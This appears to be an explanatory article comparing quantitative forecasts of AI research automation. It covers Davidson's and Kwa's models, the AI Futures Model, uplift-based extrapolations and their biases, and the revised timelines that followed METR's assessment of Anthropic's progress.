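An estimate of the share of work automated applies to one moment. To project a date for full automation from it, forecasters also have to estimate how fast the share rises as AI improves and how fast AI will improve. They usually measure improvement by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

### Davidson's framework

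Tom Davidson's 2023 framework tracks the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily perform, weighted by their economic value in 2022. Davidson guessed that going from 20% to 100% would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, and interpolated between those two shares. As AI automates more of AI research, the research speeds up and effective compute grows faster. Davidson expected a speedup of about 1.3 times with 20% of research tasks automated and 1.8 times with 40%, slightly more than the 1.25 and 1.67 that Amdahl's law gives.

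A share inferred from uplift doesn't fit this framework exactly, because it covers only the work people have handed over to AI, while Davidson counts everything AI could readily do. Davidson thought the difference would be small in AI research, where labs have strong reasons to use their own models.

Davidson's framework originally predicted that AI would be able to do all cognitive tasks by 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and that updated inputs move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

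### Kwa's logistic model

Kwa's model from February 2026, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has only eight parameters. The share of AI research tasks that AI can automate, f, follows a logistic curve. It rises fastest around 50%, then slows down and approaches 100% without reaching it. The curve is easiest to work with as odds, meaning the automated share divided by the rest:

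f / (1 − f) = (effective compute ÷ effective compute at which f is 50%)^v

The exponent v determines how much automation comes from a given gain in effective compute. Kwa's range for v implies that going from 50% to 73% automated takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

Automation then feeds back into research. If L is the number of staff, C the computing power and S the efficiency of the algorithms, S improves at the rate

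(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so automating half the tasks has the same effect as doubling the staff. Kwa puts α between about 0.1 and 0.35, which means doubling the staff speeds up research by only 7% to 27%. The higher β is, the faster discoveries get harder to find.

Kwa uses uplift to set the starting point of the projection, assuming that the share of work automated, f, was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.33x to 2x. These figures are educated guesses, based partly on asking around. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032.

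A shortcut shows how much the starting share matters. Kwa has algorithms improving 5x a year and computing power growing 2.6x, so effective compute grows 13x a year. If that rate never changed, reaching 99% would take this many years from January 2026:

| Effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% | Starting from 25% | Starting from 37.5% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5x | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
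| 17x | 6.3 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| 67x | 9.3 | 8.4 | 7.5 |

The middle cell corresponds to late 2031. Kwa's full model gives a somewhat later date because discoveries get harder and computing power grows more slowly after 2029. The date varies by just over a year across the middle row, which covers the full range of disagreement about current uplift, but by more than five years down the middle column, which covers the disagreement about v.

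Kwa's own sensitivity analysis also finds that v matters a great deal, along with β. Raising β to 0.9 delays the median to 2034. The exponent on labor has little effect, because labor and computing power are both growing quickly.

Kwa's uplift is parallel, so a 2x uplift means that AI is worth doubling the staff. Entering a serial 2x by mistake starts the model with too low a share of work automated. If parallel uplift is the square of serial uplift, the correct input is 4x, which raises the starting share from 50% to 75%. With the middle value of v, this correction brings the projected date forward by about 1.2 years.

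### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters and treats coding separately from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 105%, stopping at 100%, which it reaches at a finite level of effective compute. The modelers chose this ceiling because they think AI will eventually do every coding task, and a curve with a ceiling of exactly 100% would never reach it.

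Kwa calls the 105% ceiling somewhat arbitrary, but it strongly affects the date of full automation. Suppose AI can do 37.5% of coding tasks now, and the curve rises at the middle speed in the table above. AI would then be able to do all of them after 4.0 years with a ceiling of 105%, 3.3 years with 110%, or 5.7 years with 101%. Nobody can measure the ceiling today, because the three curves are almost identical until most of the work is automated.

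The model also allows weak substitution between coding tasks. Its parameter ρ is −2 by default, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so σ is 1/3. Kwa's model has a σ of 0. If automated tasks take no human time, a σ of 1/3 gives

parallel uplift = 1 / (1 − f)^1.5

Automating half the tasks then gives a parallel uplift of 2.8x instead of 2x. The model takes the square root of this to get a serial uplift of 1.7x.

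The same reported "2x" can therefore mean four different shares of coding automated:

| Meaning of "2x" | Share if σ = 0 | Share if σ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel uplift | 50% | 37% |
| Serial uplift (4x parallel) | 75% | 60% |

The shares in the last column are minimums. In the AI Futures Model, AI is at first only somewhat faster than people at a task it has just learned to do, so reaching a given uplift takes more automation than the column shows.

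### Moving from task length to uplift

Until mid-2026, the AI Futures Project predicted its Automated Coder milestone from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes successfully half the time. The modelers extrapolated the trend to the horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used this method and moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

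*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges two serious weaknesses in the method. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will be easier than the last, and Kwa found that changing the parameter for this could move the milestone from 2028 to 2049.

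In August 2026 the modelers therefore added two other ways to locate the milestone. One used coding uplift, which they gave the most weight, and the other used the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods predicted similar dates, which the modelers found somewhat encouraging. However, the same people chose the inputs to all three. They admit they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from a simple uplift model before setting the uplift inputs.

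### Extrapolating uplift minus 1

The simple model assumes that uplift minus 1, the gain from AI, grows exponentially:

months to milestone = doubling time × log₂((uplift at milestone − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2x now, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20x at Automated Coder. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from mid-August 2026, which puts Automated Coder in May 2028.

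| Changed input | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift now is 1.7x | 24 | August 2028 |
| Uplift now is 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| 10x at the milestone | 16 | December 2027 |
| 32x at the milestone | 25 | September 2028 |

The 1.04x figure is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, which comes from METR's late-2025 trial. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labor as a whole. The 4x figure comes from Anthropic's staff survey. The full AI Futures Model gives 32x at the milestone, but its developers expect the true figure to be a little lower.

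The projected wait is proportional to the doubling time, so doubling that time doubles the wait. The other inputs affect it less because they enter through a logarithm. Halving the current gain delays the milestone by only one doubling time. Using the lower bound of 1.04x still adds almost two years, because it makes the current gain 25 times smaller.

This is the same curve as Kwa's. If automated tasks take no human time and σ is 0, uplift is 1/(1 − f), and uplift minus 1 equals the odds f/(1 − f). When effective compute grows at a steady rate, Kwa's odds grow exponentially too. They double every 9 months with the middle value of v, and every 5 to 14 months across Kwa's range. Much of the gap between the two forecasts therefore arises because the AI Futures Project chose a doubling time at the short end of that range. With a 9-month doubling time, the simple model would put Automated Coder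 in late 2029.

The endpoints also differ. One is an uplift of 20x, which corresponds to 95% of work automated, while Kwa's is 99%, which corresponds to 100x. With Kokotajlo's inputs, getting from 20x to 100x takes another 12 months.

The full AI Futures Model forecasts faster progress than the simple one. According to a reader, its uplift-based forecast with Kokotajlo's inputs gives a median of October 2027 for Automated Coder, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031. The doubling time shrinks as the share of tasks approaches 100%, and AI also speeds up its own improvement. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

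### Whether a speedup can mark full automation

In a comment on the AI Futures Project's August post, a reader asked why any speedup of programmers should indicate when a company could do without them. The reader argued that if AI can't work without a programmer, a company that removed its programmers would get no coding done, however much faster AI had made them. The reader wanted to give much more weight to direct evidence of AI working independently. Someone replied that uplift is a reasonable proxy because AI is gradually taking over coding and will eventually do all of it.

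The milestone compares AI working alone with engineers working alone. If their output added up, a company would be indifferent between them at an uplift of 2x. The AI Futures Model has a much higher threshold because coding tasks substitute poorly for one another. An AI that can do 90% of the tasks may finish nothing by itself, even though it makes engineers up to 5.6 times as fast.

A threshold around 20x is reasonable if AI's abilities spread steadily across tasks, but uplift alone doesn't show whether they do. The reader pointed out that top programmers might get far past 32x before any manager was ready to give the work to AI directly. Managers might also start handing work to AI long before 32x. Rating which tasks AI completes without a programmer would help distinguish these cases.

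### Biases in the growth rate

Kokotajlo's doubling time comes partly from Anthropic's staff surveys. Reported coding uplift rose from 1.25x with Sonnet 4.5 to 4x with Mythos Preview seven months later. The gain over 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which gives a doubling time of about 2 months. Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term capabilities trend, so the AI Futures Project treats it as if it had come out later, which raises the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo uses 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think growth is slower.

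The first survey, unlike the second, covered only 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, who probably benefited more than typical staff at the time. If so, growth among comparable people was even faster than the two surveys show.

Employees probably also overestimate their uplift. The modelers argue that this hardly affects the doubling time unless the overestimate has been growing. If people always report three times their true gain, the factor of three cancels when one reported gain is divided by the other.

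That is true only when people overestimate the gain. If they instead report an uplift that is always 20% too high, the true uplifts are 1.04x and 3.33x. The gain then grew 56-fold rather than 12-fold, and the corrected doubling time is 2.2 months rather than 3.5. A constant exaggeration can therefore make growth look slower than it was.

If people exaggerate AI uplift more over time, it appears to grow faster than it does. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x in August implies that the 4x reported earlier in the year overstated the gain (uplift minus 1) at least threefold. If the first survey had the same bias, the true uplift then was about 1.08x, and the gain's doubling time is still 3.5 months. If the first survey was accurate, the gain grew only from 0.25 to 1, and the doubling time is 6.3 months. With the other inputs unchanged, this longer doubling time moves the simple model's date from November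 2027 to November 2028.

There is good reason to expect the exaggeration to grow. In METR's two examples, AI makes pull requests twice as fast and then five times as fast. From the first to the second, the gain on the engineer's old tasks doubles from 33% to 67%, but the gain on new tasks quadruples from 50% to 200%. Staff who answer honestly about their current work would therefore report twice as many doublings of the gain as their old tasks show.

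The value multipliers from METR's survey imply slower growth. The rise from 1.3x in March 2025 to 2x in March 2026 gives a doubling time of about 7 months, and the forecast of 2.5x for March 2027 gives one of about 20 months. With a starting uplift of 2x and a threshold of 20x, the first rate puts Automated Coder in August 2028 and the second in 2033. The respondents estimated the 2025 figure from memory a year later, though, and value isn't the same as coding speed. Their forecast may also reflect a habit of expecting linear rather than exponential growth.

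Field trials can also have a changing bias, but in the opposite direction. As coding agents spread during 2025, METR's second trial lost more of the developers and tasks that AI helped most, so it underestimated AI's benefit by more as AI improved. It is also impossible to calculate a doubling time from the first trial to the second, because AI slowed developers down in the first, and a negative gain can't become positive by doubling.

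In METR's pilot with the training script, Fable 5 gave a 1.8x speedup over Opus 4.6. The pilot avoids most of these problems because the researchers assigned the models at random. METR could repeat it with each new model to get a growth rate without asking anyone to estimate their own speed.

The simple model also requires the uplift over no AI. If the older model gave an uplift of 1.1x on this task, the newer one gave 1.98x, and the gain (uplift minus one) doubled 3.3 times. If the older model gave 3x, the newer one gave 5.4x, and the gain doubled 1.1 times. The same experimental result, a 1.8x uplift from the older model to the newer one, is therefore consistent with doubling times that differ by a factor of about three.

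### Kwa and Lifland on whether uplift narrows the forecast

Kwa published the simple model with the claim that even rough estimates of uplift could give much tighter confidence intervals than time horizons do. Lifland doubted this because there was very little evidence about current uplift or its trend, and because the logistic curve was itself an assumption. Lifland could accept that uplift might do as well as time horizons or slightly better, but not that it would do much better.

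Kwa replied that a model should have to fit the past. Kwa understood the AI Futures Model's median parallel uplift for the start of 2026 to be 1.6x, which by Amdahl's law means 37.5% of the work was automated. If AI had automated at most 20% a year earlier, the ratio of automated to unautomated work grew at least 2.4-fold in 2025. At that slope, AI research would be 95% automated by the time AI could handle tasks that take a person 14 years. The AI Futures Model's median requirement for Automated Coder was tasks that take 125 years, so Kwa thought the slowest forecasts, such as 2049, were already hard to defend.

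The argument depends heavily on two numbers that nobody had measured. If effective compute kept growing as it did in 2025, the dates for 95% automation would be:

| Share in January 2025 | Share in January 2026 | 95% automated |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 2040 |
| 20% | 37.5% | late 2029 |
| 20% | 50% | early 2028 |
| 10% | 25% | late 2029 |

The first three rows cover Kwa's own range for January 2026 and give dates from 2028 to 2040. That is not much narrower than the 2028 to 2049 range that Kwa criticized in the time-horizon method. Lifland corrected the median to 1.8x during the exchange, which alone would bring the second row's date forward by about a year.

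Kwa makes a stronger case against late dates than for any particular early one. The 20% is a maximum, and METR's early-2025 trial found no speedup. Lowering the 20% to 10% brings even the most pessimistic estimate for 2026 forward by a decade. Kwa also said the remaining doubt is whether later automation will be as easy as the early automation already seen.

The two agreed that using uplift directly could plausibly be the better method by the end of 2026, and the AI Futures Project adopted it in August. The modelers still describe time horizons as easier to measure. Lifland also thought Kwa's model was implausibly confident of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa reported being less confident than the model. In August, Brendan Halstead similarly cut the AI Futures Model's 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

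### Forecasts after METR's assessment

METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* estimates that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

They now focus on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November all the forecasters on the team expected it in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much. They reached this view with several methods:

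| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7x | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much uplift each point of capability adds | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating Anthropic's task ratings | late 2027 |
| Extrapolating self-reported labor uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |

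The February date deserves the least weight. The model gave the actual outcome less than a 4% chance, so something is probably wrong with it, and keeping only the runs that match the outcome doesn't fix that. In a typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show a speedup of only 1.2x in May, the predicted dates moved later. They wrote the update quickly and warn that it may contain errors.

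The other methods share much of their evidence. They use METR's estimate, Anthropic's ratings of its own work, or reports from Anthropic's employees, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among five independent forecasts would be. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it.

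The self-reports continue the earlier trend. Anthropic's staff reported about 4x uplift in March and 12x in October, so the gain (uplift minus one) rose from 3 to 11. It therefore doubled every 3.7 months, close to the 3.5 months the AI Futures Project calculated from the earlier surveys. Putting 12x into the simple model with that doubling time gives 20x in January 2027. But the October figure came from informal polls about people's own work, not just coding. If reported uplift passes 20x and Anthropic still needs its engineers, the most likely explanation is that staff are reporting uplift on new tasks.

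METR's result is also hard to reconcile with Kwa's model. The previous section's backward calculation implied that AI made AI R&D 2.08 times as fast. With Kwa's α at 0.2, near the middle of its range, that speedup requires a parallel uplift of 39x, which corresponds to automating 97% of the work. With α at the top of its range, it still requires 8x, or 88%. Both shares are far above the 26% of research work that Claude was leading in August. Either staff time matters more for progress than Kwa assumed, or AI contributed less than METR guessed.

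Davidson calls the assessment a strong reason to expect full automation sooner, since AI seems to be both closer to it and approaching it faster. Whether progress keeps accelerating afterward depends on a loop in which better AI supplies more research labor, which produces more research and, in turn, better AI. Davidson points out that even people who doubt that AI caused the recent speedup should revise their view of this loop. If AI labor didn't cause the speedup, the same amount of research must now produce more progress, which would also strengthen the loop.

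The most extreme projection is Cotra's naive extrapolation, which reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year. But Davidson points out that some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs, in which case adding researchers, human or AI, wouldn't be enough to find them.
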